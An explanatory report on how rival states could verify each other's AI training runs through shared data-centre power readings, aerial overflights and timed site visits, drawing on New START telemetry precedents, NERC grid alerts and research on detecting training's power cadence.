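# Cooperative measures that let rival states observe AI development: shared power readings, overflights and timed site visits

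## What a training run shows to outsiders, and what cooperation adds

A cooperative measure is a step a state takes to let a rival observe something it otherwise could not see, or could not see as well. Nuclear arms control used such measures heavily. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors confirmed the number of warheads on deployed missiles and counted the weapons on bombers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls that arrangement a suggestive precedent for inspecting data centres, the buildings that house large numbers of computers.

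To observe a rival's development of artificial intelligence (AI), a state needs to observe large training runs, the long computations that produce new models. A state that has told a rival about such a run could back up the announcement by sending readings from the data centre's electricity meter, letting the rival's aircraft photograph the site from the air, or receiving the rival's visitors during the run. How much the rival would learn from these measures depends on what a training run looks like from outside.

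### What happens during a run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, and inference is the use of a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A frontier training run, which aims to match or beat the most capable existing models, spreads the work over thousands of specialised chips. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then pool their results, update the model and start again, about once a second. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so the building's electricity use rises and falls with each cycle. This pattern is called the iteration cadence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) argue in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a meter on the building's supply could detect it, but they have so far shown this only on simulated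 data.

The cycle repeats for weeks or months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold for large-scale computing at thousands of AI chips in use for multiple months. The computing used to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief for policymakers from the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

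A large training run takes tens to hundreds of megawatts (MW) of electricity. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100s, or newer chips of equal capacity, draws about 10 MW around the clock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, which is within the range of the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers.

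Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which has to leave the building. At 10 MW, this takes large water-cooled chiller plants or arrays of cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that 10,000 chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and that only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so the equipment looks out of place. A site a tenth as large can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found at hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

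After the main run, developers train the model further. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Developers also test the model, often use it inside the company, and may eventually release it to the public. These stages overlap, and some leave much stronger traces outside the building than others. The table's entries on cooling, heat and the one-second cycle are based on the published work above, while those on the later stages are inferences from the type of computing each stage involves.

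| Event | Trace outside the building | Visible without the host's help? |
|---|---|---|
| New cluster of chips switched on | Finished construction, working cooling plant, waste heat, a large and steady electricity load | Mostly yes, by satellite |
| Training run started | Higher load if the chips stood idle before; the one-second cycle appears in the power draw | Hardly; any other heavy work would give off the same heat |
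| Training run ended | The cycle stops; the load falls unless other work takes over the chips | Hardly; a crash and a successful finish look alike |
| Later reinforcement learning | Probably a mixture, since the model generates attempts (inference) between updates (training) | No |
| Testing | Little or none; inference on a small share of the chips | No |
| Internal use | An inference load, much like the load from serving customers | No |
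| Public release | None needed; the developer announces it and the rival can try the product | Yes |

The easiest event for outsiders to detect is the appearance of a new cluster, which happens before the model exists. A rival would probably care most about when a capable model passes its tests and is put to use inside the organisation that built it, but this leaves almost nothing to photograph or meter. Baker and colleagues note that a developer who keeps a model for internal use, for instance to speed up its own AI research, could also delay the economic and scientific effects that might otherwise reveal the model.

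A training run also need not stay in one building. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let geographically separate data centres act as one. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately start from the pessimistic assumption that splitting a run across sites loses almost no efficiency. If that holds, an observer with excellent evidence about one site may be seeing only a fraction of the run.

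### What counts as a cooperative measure

Suppose a state, the host, tells a rival, the observer, that a training run on 100,000 H100s will begin at a named data centre on 1 March and last three months. The observer has nothing to check this bare notification against. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and the companies that supply the computing power confirm the notification before they grant access. This would help a domestic regulator a good deal but a rival state much less, because those companies will usually answer to the host.

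The observer also has its national technical means, the satellites and other instruments a state uses to observe another without its cooperation. These are good at detecting large data centres but poor at showing what happens inside them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and think they may struggle even to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, with the cooling plant as the main clue. Infrared images help somewhat, since a data centre in constant use may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods can show the broad shape of another state's effort, such as its investment in chips and power plants, but cannot reliably provide detailed knowledge of its computing.

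Under a cooperative measure, the host of the March run provides what those instruments cannot, such as a stream of meter readings, permission for an overflight or a scheduled site visit. A measure is cooperative if the host consents to it, so the same instrument can be cooperative in one case and a national technical means in another. Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by how much consent they need, and they place both energy monitoring and aerial observation among the methods a state can use on its own. For energy, they have in mind grid data obtained by espionage, or devices that measure activity on the grid. The classification fits aerial observation poorly because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, a state can refuse overflight, so an aircraft needs either permission or stealth, whereas a satellite needs neither. Wasil and colleagues also allow for a middle case, in which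 a treaty like the START agreements would strengthen remote sensing through promises not to interfere with it and to exchange data.

Verification requires more than a cooperative measure does. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification therefore needs a rule, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs, and has to establish that nobody is breaking it anywhere, which is hard because it means proving a negative. To support such a claim, Baker and colleagues require evidence that the host has accounted for all the work done in its known data centres and that it has no hidden ones. A cooperative measure can exist without any rule about AI. The host says that something is happening at a certain place and lets the observer look there.

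This makes the observer's job easier, and it also changes which lies the observer has to look for. A cheat under a ceiling would hide a run or understate it, but without a ceiling a host might prefer to exaggerate. It could keep its chips busy with pointless work to look further ahead than it is. The bluff would be expensive, since it needs months of electricity and either real chips or some other very large load. It would still be possible, and a regime designed only to catch hidden training might miss it.

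### Sending data, permitting a look from above, admitting people

Power telemetry uses a meter on the supply cable, with readings that reach the observer as the operator takes them or after a delay. The meter can run day and night for the whole of a declared run, which neither an aircraft nor a visiting team can easily match. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, regards electricity data as less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier to share. That judgement concerns the search for unknown data centres, for which ordinary utility records may be enough. Readings fine enough to show a one-second cycle carry more information, and a host might be less willing to share them. The observer also has to trust the meter. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests power meters that detect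 tampering and can authenticate their readings remotely, but adds that such devices cannot confirm what is being computed.

Compared with a satellite, an aircraft offers centimetre-scale detail and a slanted view that shows walls and equipment a camera directly overhead would miss. Its main limitation, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, is that it still records only the building's exterior, though more precisely. A flight is also brief, so it can document the cooling plant only at one moment, and the host will normally know that it is coming.

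Visitors can go inside the site, look at racks, cables and cooling pipes, ask questions, and compare what they find with what the host declared. How much more they learn depends on the terms of the visit. Wasil and colleagues describe inspectors who would catalogue chip identifiers, read the chips' activity logs and examine records of large training runs. They consider periodic visits, short-notice visits and a permanent presence. A visit timed to a declared run could involve far less, perhaps a walk through the hall and a look at a control screen. Even that would bring a rival's experts close to valuable equipment. Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would reassure an observer is believed to make the host less secure.

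### Five questions for each measure

People tend to treat evidence for one fact about a training run as evidence for others, so they can easily overestimate what a measure shows. The five questions below help keep these facts separate, using the March run on 100,000 H100s as the example.

1. Did the event happen? The observer wants some sign that heavy computing began at the declared site, as opposed to an announcement followed by nothing.
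2. When did it happen? A continuous record could place the start within minutes. A single photograph can show only that the cooling plant was running when the camera passed.
3. How large was it? A load near 130 MW would fit the declared number of chips. To get from electricity to the amount of computing takes further assumptions about the chips and how hard they worked.
4. Of what kind was it? The same chips can train a model or serve customers, and the same load can come from something else entirely. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, Koopmanschap and Barten report, with single sites of up to 500 MW and the same flat demand through day and night.
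5. What capability resulted? The answer lies in the finished model, and two runs with identical dates and megawatts can produce models of very different ability.

The last question deserves the most caution. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger, which they acknowledge is rough and chosen partly because it is tractable. It is rough because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and later training adds abilities that the main run did not produce. They accept that future agreements may have to cover this later training. Access to the model itself would help but would not settle the question. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify directly, even for their developers.

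### Where earlier proposals place these tools

None of the three tools is new to the literature on AI agreements. Four overviews discuss them, in rather different roles.

| Work | Electricity | View from above | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A unilateral method for finding unauthorised data centres and training runs | Part of remote sensing, also unilateral | Need the host's consent; inspectors check chips, logs and training records |
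| Scher and Thiergart | Analysis of power grids to find hidden sites; at known sites, a comparison of expected and actual draw to reveal undeclared chips | Visual and infrared satellites, to find data centres under construction or in use | The basis of the scheme that states could adopt soonest: count the chips, then make sure they stay put |
| Baker and colleagues | Meters inside data centres, as part of one of six main layers of verification | A supplement, for finding hidden data centres | Inspections for undeclared clusters, as a supplement |
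| Harack and colleagues | Electrical infrastructure, as one component of verification | Satellite imagery, as a unilateral technique | Human inspectors, as one component of verification |

Koopmanschap and Barten count how often such tools appear in eight proposals, including these four. Seven include on-site inspectors, five aerial surveillance and five monitoring of power consumption. They also sort the tools by purpose, which is more informative than the totals. They place inspectors among the policies for keeping known facilities within the rules, and aerial surveillance and power monitoring among those for finding undeclared facilities.

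Published assessments of detection apply only in part to cooperative measures, which use aircraft and meters to observe declared sites rather than to find hidden ones. Much of the pessimism about detection concerns small or disguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge data centres mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s, with a sharp decline below that, and think a state bent on concealment might hide larger ones too. These limits matter little at a declared site, because the host has supplied its location. The difficulty there is determining what the data centre is doing, since a cooling tower is excellent evidence that a data centre exists but weak evidence that a particular training run began on 1 March.

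Power readings come closest to the activity, and Baker and colleagues give them the most prominent place of the four. Their design combines the meter with a confidential account, supplied by the host, of the work its chips have done. Physically secured computers check whether that account is accurate, for instance by reproducing parts of the work. The meter helps to estimate how much computing took place in total, so that the host cannot leave out a large job. Baker and colleagues list several parts of this scheme as unsolved technical problems. If a host sends only power readings, the observer can estimate the total but has no account to check against it, and has to work out from the electricity alone what the chips were doing.

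## Shared power readings: the size and timing of a run

An electricity meter records only energy. To estimate from its readings how many chips are working or how much computing they did, the observer needs some arithmetic and several facts that only the host can supply. The dates of a run are easier to determine, provided the load changes when the run begins. These estimates all require a meter that covers the site's whole power supply, and arranging that takes more care than the arithmetic.

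### Placing the meter

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the path of electricity from the grid to the chip. It enters the site at the grid connection and passes through transformers and an uninterruptible power supply, which keeps the equipment running through short outages. It then reaches the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. A meter could measure power at any of these points.

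A meter at the grid connection can be installed without anyone entering a computer hall, but it measures the whole site, including the cooling plant, offices and any other buildings. Meters on the supply to each building would measure a hall that trains models separately from a neighbouring hall that serves customers. Rack meters would measure power closest to the chips, but a large site would need many of them. A rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin NVL72 system draws 190 to 230 kW, according to Mughees and colleagues, so 125 MW of computing equipment could require foreign instruments on around 600 racks in the most sensitive room on the site.

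Operators can already read the power draw of individual chips through software. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) sampled H100s this way every tenth of a second, and they cite an error of about ±5% for Nvidia's readings. That is accurate enough for the observer, but the host controls the software and could make it show any value.

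For a measure concerned only with size and timing, meters on the buildings plus one at the grid connection look like the best compromise. The observer can also check the two sets of readings against each other. Mughees and colleagues put losses in a site's distribution wiring at 2–3% of the energy it imports. If meters on every building and the cooling plant together recorded 10% less energy than the meter at the grid connection, the observer could reasonably ask where the missing energy went.

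### Ownership, seals and signatures

New START had to let one state bring instruments onto the other's territory, though not power meters. The treaty's US-Russian implementing body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, settled the details in a series of agreements that began with *Agreement Number 1* (2012). Under the fourth agreement, equipment for detecting tampering had to be a commercial product that both sides could buy. The inspecting side named the manufacturer and model in advance, and the host had 30 days to accept or refuse and could also examine the equipment. The seventh agreement let both sides put their own seals on the cases that held the inspectors' radiation detectors. It also required any detector that could measure radiation other than neutrons to be removed from the host's territory.

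A power-meter agreement could borrow these rules, though this is an extrapolation from the treaty, not a published scheme. The observer would supply a commercial meter, the host would buy an identical one and take it apart, and both would seal the casing of the installed meter. By analogy with the neutron detectors, the host could reject any meter that could sample faster than the agreed rate, so it would not have to trust the observer to leave the extra speed unused.

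The host could also own the instrument. The fifth agreement covered inspections of American Trident II missiles. The Americans measured the position of a cover twice themselves, while the inspectors watched and read the results. The average had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark. If the host owned the power meter, the observer would watch its calibration, and the two sides would agree on the permitted error beforehand.

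The readings then have to reach the observer unaltered. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has suggested meters that authenticate their readings remotely. Roughly, such a meter would keep a secret key inside its sealed casing and use it to sign each reading, along with the time and a running number. The observer would use a matching public key to check that each reading came from that meter, and the running numbers to check that none is missing. Signatures cannot rule out a second cable that carries power around the meter, so the observer also needs a wiring diagram and at least one visit to compare it with the actual cables.

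### Power that never crosses the grid connection

Many data centres have their own generators and batteries, and a meter at the grid connection does not measure the power they supply. Mughees and colleagues describe how a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024 led data centres there to move about 1,500 MW of demand to on-site backup systems. A similar fault in July 2026 shifted more than 3,000 MW. An observer relying on grid meters would have concluded that a lot of computing had stopped, although the servers on backup power could keep running.

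A host could do the same thing deliberately, with gas turbines that run for months. The observer therefore needs a meter on every source, and the quantity to watch is the sum:

*site use = grid supply + on-site generation + battery output − battery charging − power sent back to the grid*

Batteries are a smaller worry than unmetered generators. Suppose a site draws 30 MW when its chips are idle and 150 MW when they train a model. Batteries would have to deliver 120 megawatt-hours (MWh) to hide that rise for an hour and 288,000 MWh to hide it for 100 days, and they would first have to be charged with that energy. They can obscure when a run starts, perhaps by hours, but the monthly total would still reveal the run. An unmetered generator could hide the extra load for as long as its fuel lasted.

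### From megawatts to operations

Developers usually state the size of a training run as a number of operations, the individual additions and multiplications that the chips carry out. The conversion from power is a single line:

*computing = (site power ÷ overhead ratio ÷ power per chip) × peak rate × utilisation × time*

The overhead ratio is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the rest of its server. The peak rate is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that rate it achieves.

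If a site draws 150 MW for 100 days and has an overhead ratio of 1.2, 125 MW reaches the computing equipment, enough for about 66,000 chips at 1.9 kW each. If each chip has a peak rate of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 35% of it, together they perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run comes to about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

The overhead ratio adds the least uncertainty to the estimate. Mughees and colleagues assume 1.1 to 1.2 for data centres, and changing the ratio from 1.2 to 1.1 raises the result by only 9%. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives an example with a ratio of 2, but that is typical of a very small data centre, where half the electricity goes to cooling and power supply. The observer can measure the ratio if the host allows separate meters on the computing equipment.

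Power per chip is easier to get wrong, because the figure on the chip's data sheet leaves out the rest of the server. The Congressional Research Service gives a maximum rating of 350 to 700 watts for advanced AI chips. But a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kW in measurements by Latif and colleagues, cited by Vercellino and colleagues. That is 1.05 kW per chip, including power used by the processors, memory and other parts of the server. The manufacturer rated the whole server at 10.2 kW, so an observer who divided the metered power by that rating would count 18% too few chips.

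Differences between generations of chips matter more. Vera Rubin racks, with 72 chips each, draw 2.6 to 3.2 kW per chip, so the 1.9 kW in the example falls between an H100 and the newest hardware. The same 125 MW could power about 119,000 H100s or as few as 39,000 Vera Rubin chips. The host therefore has to declare which chips it has, and the observer has to take the peak rate from the manufacturer's specification for that model. The peak rate used here, 2.5 × 10¹⁵, is assumed.

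An observer can estimate the total number of operations in a run without knowing how many chips it used. The calculation needs only the energy total from the meter and the peak number of operations that the declared chip performs per joule, the basic unit of energy. More chips at lower power each give the same total, as long as the number of operations per joule stays the same. An error in the chip count therefore doesn't affect the estimate by itself, but an error about the type of chip does, because newer chips usually perform more operations with the same electricity.

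Utilisation is the weakest input. The word can mean the share of time a chip is busy or the share of its possible operations that it performs. Mughees and colleagues write that utilisation in training often approaches 80%, and the Congressional Research Service cites an average of 93% for one eight-chip test. Figures that high generally describe time spent busy. A chip can be busy all day and still perform only a third of the operations it is capable of, because much of that time goes to moving data or waiting for other chips. Power readings hardly reveal the difference, since inefficient work can draw nearly as much power as efficient work.

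The number format adds another uncertainty. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit ones, which roughly double the peak rate. The table applies both uncertainties to the 150 MW example and assumes the same utilisation for either format.

| Utilisation | Operations at the standard peak rate | Operations at double the peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.1 × 10²⁶ |
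| 35% | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 9.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 7.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

The highest value is four times the lowest, even though the site, chips and electricity use are the same. If the computing used in frontier runs doubles every six months, a factor of four is about a year of growth, so the estimate would do little to help an observer tell whether the rival is level or a year ahead.

The readings are more useful for setting an upper limit. Even at 100% utilisation and the doubled rate, the example site could not exceed 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. If the host claimed a run of 10²⁸ operations there in that time, the readings would show that the claim was false. They provide no lower limit, because the host could be running pointless work as a bluff.

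### What monthly, hourly and minute-by-minute readings reveal

The parties can choose how often the meter takes a reading separately from how soon the observer receives it. A meter could record every minute but send the file once a month, a delay the host might prefer for its own protection. The recording interval determines what the observer can eventually learn.

Monthly totals are enough for the calculation above if the site does nothing but the declared run. They also give a rough idea of capacity, since a site that averages 150 MW for a month must have the equipment to use it. But they are a poor guide to timing. An average of 90 MW for March could mean that the site idled at 30 MW until the middle of the month and then trained at 150 MW, or that it ran at 90 MW throughout.

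Hourly readings show when a run starts and ends. A rise from 30 to 150 MW between nine and ten in the morning is easy to see, and so is the fall at the end. In between, according to Mughees and colleagues, training looks at this resolution much like a large and fairly steady industrial load. Inference for customers rises and falls with demand in regular daily and weekly cycles. Hourly data can therefore show that a site mainly serves the public, but a flat line is weaker evidence of training because cryptocurrency mines also produce one.

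Interruptions shorter than an hour are ambiguous in hourly averages. The average would fall to 110 MW if the run stopped completely for 20 minutes, or if a third of the chips sat idle for the whole hour. Minute-by-minute readings distinguish these cases and also show whether the operator brought the chips up all at once or in stages. Over a whole run, they would give the observer a fairly good log of every crash and restart.

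Some events are too brief for even one-minute readings to show clearly. Mughees and colleagues describe pauses, for instance while the system saves its progress, in which a site's power drops within seconds towards an idle level of 20–25% and then recovers just as fast. A ten-second pause at the example site would lower the reading for that minute from 150 to about 130 MW, so the observer would see a dip but not its shape. Only much more frequent readings could capture the one-second cycle of training itself.

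### Runs that are split, and sites that are already busy

Suppose the host divides the 150 MW run equally among five sites. Each draws 30 MW and performs about 10²⁶ operations, so an observer with a meter at only one site would underestimate the run by a factor of five. An observer with meters at all five can add up the totals, but cannot easily tell from the readings whether the sites are working on one model or five smaller ones.

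The timing of dips in power use might show whether several sites are working on the same run. If the sites train in sync, a failure at one should hold up the others, and their power readings would dip at the same moments. Sites that exchange results only occasionally could keep running without each other and leave no such pattern. The host could also rent part of the capacity in a third country, whose government would have to agree to a meter there.

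Power readings at declared sites can miss part of a run. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that international inspections for nuclear weapons programs at first concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A host that wants to appear slower than it is could meter one site honestly and do the rest of the run elsewhere.

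The measure also fails, for a different reason, if the site was already busy. Chips are expensive, so an operator has good reason to keep them in use until the declared run begins. Training and inference draw comparable amounts of power, according to Mughees and colleagues, so the load might rise only from 145 to 150 MW on 1 March, and a warm afternoon could cause the same rise by increasing the need for cooling. The readings would still show that the site had enough capacity for the run, but they would not confirm its start date. If the chips had been serving customers, the daily swings in load would disappear from the hourly record when the run began. If they had been training a different model, the observer might see only a brief dip, or nothing.

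The host could fix this by stopping all work at the site for one hour before the declared start. The load would fall to the idle level and rise again at the announced time. An hour is 0.04% of a 100-day run, so the lost computing would hardly matter, though the local grid operator would want warning of a 120 MW swing. The pause would show that something stopped and something started when the host said it would, but the same program could resume where it left off.

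### What American operators already report

Operators in the United States mostly do not give detailed power readings to a grid company or regulator, so a host there would have few existing readings to forward. *Information Is Power*, Maksimov's argument for compulsory reporting, explains that operators state their peak demand when they apply for a grid connection, so that the utility can build enough capacity. No standard rule makes them report how much they then consume or how the load behaves. Most large companies publish one electricity figure for the whole organisation, which in Amazon's case could combine data centres with warehouses and grocery stores. Maksimov writes that of thirteen large operators Masanet and colleagues examined in 2024, only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware.

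Voluntary surveys have done no better. The Congressional Research Service reports that nine of the 50 data centres approached in a federal pilot study responded. Vercellino and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies rarely disclose their facilities' loads, which they regard as commercially sensitive.

Grid engineers have recently begun asking for more. On 4 May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's high-voltage grid, issued a highest-level alert. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to incidents in which, within seconds, customers cut large loads and strong oscillations appeared, leaving operators little or no time to react.

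The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asks grid companies to collect much of what a rival state would need. The list covers the expected minimum and maximum load in each season, the share used by computing equipment, the fastest expected rise and fall in megawatts per minute, and on-site generators and batteries. Grid companies should also ask what each facility is used for, with AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining as separate categories and a percentage for each if a site has several uses. Converting a site from one use to another, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, should trigger a new technical review.

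Most of these are the operator's forecasts and descriptions, not measurements. The alert also recommends installing recorders where data centres connect to the grid, which would run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when a disturbance occurs. These would be useful for an agreement to share power readings, because the grid company would hold a record that the data centre's operator does not control. A rival might still doubt the record, since the grid company also answers to the host state's laws.

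Grid companies may not take all seven actions in the alert. NERC's July update says they "must implement" them, but the alert itself says that it creates no mandatory obligation and that nobody will face penalties for failing to act. Companies do have to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, and NERC passes the American responses to the federal energy regulator only in anonymous, combined form. NERC is also working to register data centres and similar loads of 20 MW and above, which would include every site large enough to matter here.

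### Missile-test telemetry as a precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, once exchanged readings from their long-range missile tests, which both sides regarded as highly secret. During a test, instruments on the missile measure quantities such as acceleration, temperature and the moment each stage separates. The missile broadcasts these readings, called telemetry, to receivers on the ground or at sea.

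The START treaty of 1991 limited how many warheads a missile could carry and how heavy a load it could lift. Flight data helped each side check these limits, which made sharing the data a critical part of the treaty, according to *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation fact sheet on START's successor. Under the *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (United States Department of State), the testing side had 65 days after every flight test of a land-based or submarine-launched long-range missile to hand over recordings of the missile's entire broadcast. It also had to provide at least five acceleration values per second, to a precision better than a tenth of a metre per second squared.

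Raw recordings were not enough, so the protocol required the testing side to explain how the data were encoded and to name the measurements and conversion factors needed to work out acceleration, stage separation and the release of warheads. It did not have to explain the rest of the data. A state sharing power readings would similarly need to provide the type of chip, the overhead ratio and a plan of the meters. Under the protocol, the sender also had to identify any period without a usable recording. If the recipient complained of missing data, the sender had 45 days to explain or, if possible, provide new copies.

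START let each side encrypt part of the broadcast on at most two tests a year of one existing type of missile, and on tests of former and retired types. The encryption could cover only the front section, which carries the warheads, after it had separated from the rest of the missile. A further annex, the United States Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, barred the receiving side from publishing what it received.

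New START, signed in 2010, kept the exchange but reduced it. According to the fact sheet, the two sides would share data on an agreed equal number of launches, up to five a year. Each annual *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* from the Bilateral Consultative Commission between 2012 and 2019 set the number at one launch per side.

The terms were also narrower under the treaty's telemetry annex, which the United States Government publishes. A state could not encrypt the shared data from launches it might offer, but it could block access to data from all other launches by any method. Neither side shared data from the warheads' re-entry vehicles. The recordings ran from the ignition of the first stage to the command that separated the payload, or to a loss of control if that came first. Each side had 60 days after the annual decision to deliver them. In 2018 the decision came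 on 19 April, so data from a launch in early January 2017 could have arrived as late as the middle of June 2018.

The exchange shrank mainly because New START could be verified without it. The treaty did not restrict the development of new types of missile, so neither side had to work out a missile's technical characteristics to check compliance. The Arms Control Center quotes the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, as saying that "we don't need telemetry to monitor compliance with this treaty". The two sides kept sharing data to promote openness, the fact sheet says. According to the Arms Control Center, the Russians also objected to sharing test data because they were building new missiles and the Americans were not, so an equal rule would have revealed more about Russia.

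Without a ceiling on AI training, shared power readings would be like telemetry under New START, useful for openness but not needed to enforce a rule. A host might accept them more readily for that reason, but might also offer very little. Under New START, each side chose which of the previous year's launches to disclose after they had taken place. Copying this rule in an AI agreement would be particularly damaging, because a host could wait until several runs had finished and then release the readings from the least impressive one. Requiring the host to name the site and start the meter before a run begins would remove that choice.

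## Whether power readings can tell training from other work

A meter that takes several readings a second can record the one-second cycle of training, called the iteration cadence, which slower readings miss. Inference has no such regular pattern, so the cadence is evidence that a site is training models, but doesn't prove it. Inspectors can learn little from the cadence about how much work the site is doing.

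### Why training has a rhythm

In each training cycle, a chip runs the model on its data, then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Both steps draw close to full power. The chips then exchange results, but the exchange cannot finish until the slowest chip is ready, so thousands of chips drop to lower power at the same moment. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, describe the large and growing power swings this causes.

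Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a mathematical model of these swings from published measurements. In their model, the calculating phase fills 55–80% of each cycle, power falls by about 30% while the chips synchronise, and the cycle repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. At a site that draws 150 MW in training and 30 MW when idle, a 30% drop in the 120 MW difference would be a swing of 36 MW. Scher and Thiergart quote an account of the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in which power fluctuated by tens of megawatts across the data centre. NERC has warned that a large site's demand may fall by 300 MW in moments as one phase of training ends and then climb back just as fast, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

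Chips that serve customers also work in steps, generating a little text for a batch of requests each time. But requests arrive at random, and the software adds and removes them at every step, so the work varies from one step to the next. Reading a new prompt also takes more power than generating the answer. As a result, power use fluctuates over a wide range of frequencies, with no single rhythm.

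The difference grows with the number of chips. If the power use of 10,000 chips rises and falls together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. If the chips fluctuate independently, most of the ups and downs cancel, and the total swing is only about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) that of one chip. Chips in a training run have to keep pace with each other because they share their results, while servers that answer different customers do not.

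The cadence varies, though. Every chip waits for the slowest, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies of working clusters in which such faults cut speed by tens of per cent for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over the day shifted speed by another 1–2%. A run that completes one cycle a second in the morning might complete only 0.8 by the afternoon, and a test that looks for a strong fluctuation at one fixed frequency could stop detecting it.

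### Detecting the cadence at the site meter

Kimpson and colleagues designed a test that tracks the cadence as it changes. They had no recordings from a real site, so they used Ko and Zhu's model to simulate five-minute traces of site power. Half of the traces contained a large training run, which took 90% of the power used for AI work. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt an existing model, shared the rest. In the other half, inference replaced the large run but the small jobs stayed, so the test had to detect the large run and not just any training.

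It divides a trace into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz (cycles per second). It then searches for a path of strong fluctuation whose frequency changes only gradually from one piece to the next. Researchers use similar methods to follow faint tones in sonar recordings and to search for gravitational waves. A training cadence produces a path that stays strong for most of the five minutes, while inference produces scattered peaks that do not connect.

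The researchers set the threshold so that the test falsely detected a large training run in 1% of traces that had none. With 200 traces of each kind at every level of drift, it detected all the training runs when the cadence typically wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. The theoretical best was at most four percentage points higher. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence but only 59% when the cadence wandered by 0.1 Hz.

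These results require a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% when each reading was averaged over a full second, because that covers a whole cycle and the peaks and dips largely cancel. With one reading a second, detection was 33%. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter has no filter against fast fluctuations. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings a second.

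This is much faster than minute-by-minute recording, but it is still an ordinary task for grid instruments. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports that a NERC guideline recommends high-speed monitoring devices that can detect oscillations.

An observer should not act on a single five-minute result. A day contains 288 of them, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined each day's results into one test, which raised three false alarms across 2,000 simulated days without a large run.

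For a declared run, the cadence could help show whether a site that was already busy changed its work on the announced date, which total power alone does not settle. If the chips had been serving customers until 1 March, the cadence should appear in the record that day even if the total load hardly moved. If they had been training another model, the frequency of the cadence would probably change, because it depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each cycle and the connections between chips. A changed frequency is weaker evidence than a new cadence, because an operator may adjust some of these settings in the middle of a run. Both uses are inferences from how the cadence arises, and the study did not test them.

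The biggest weakness of the study is its synthetic data. According to Kimpson and colleagues, Ko and Zhu found that their simulated training power resembled public power traces and matched the experience of data-centre engineers. Ko and Zhu could not compare it numerically with measurements from a whole site, because operators keep those private. The simulated inference power has less support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it from published descriptions of how serving systems work and have not checked it against measured power. The 1% false-alarm rate depends on this inference simulation, so an observer would have to set the threshold again at each real site, using readings from a period known to contain no large run.

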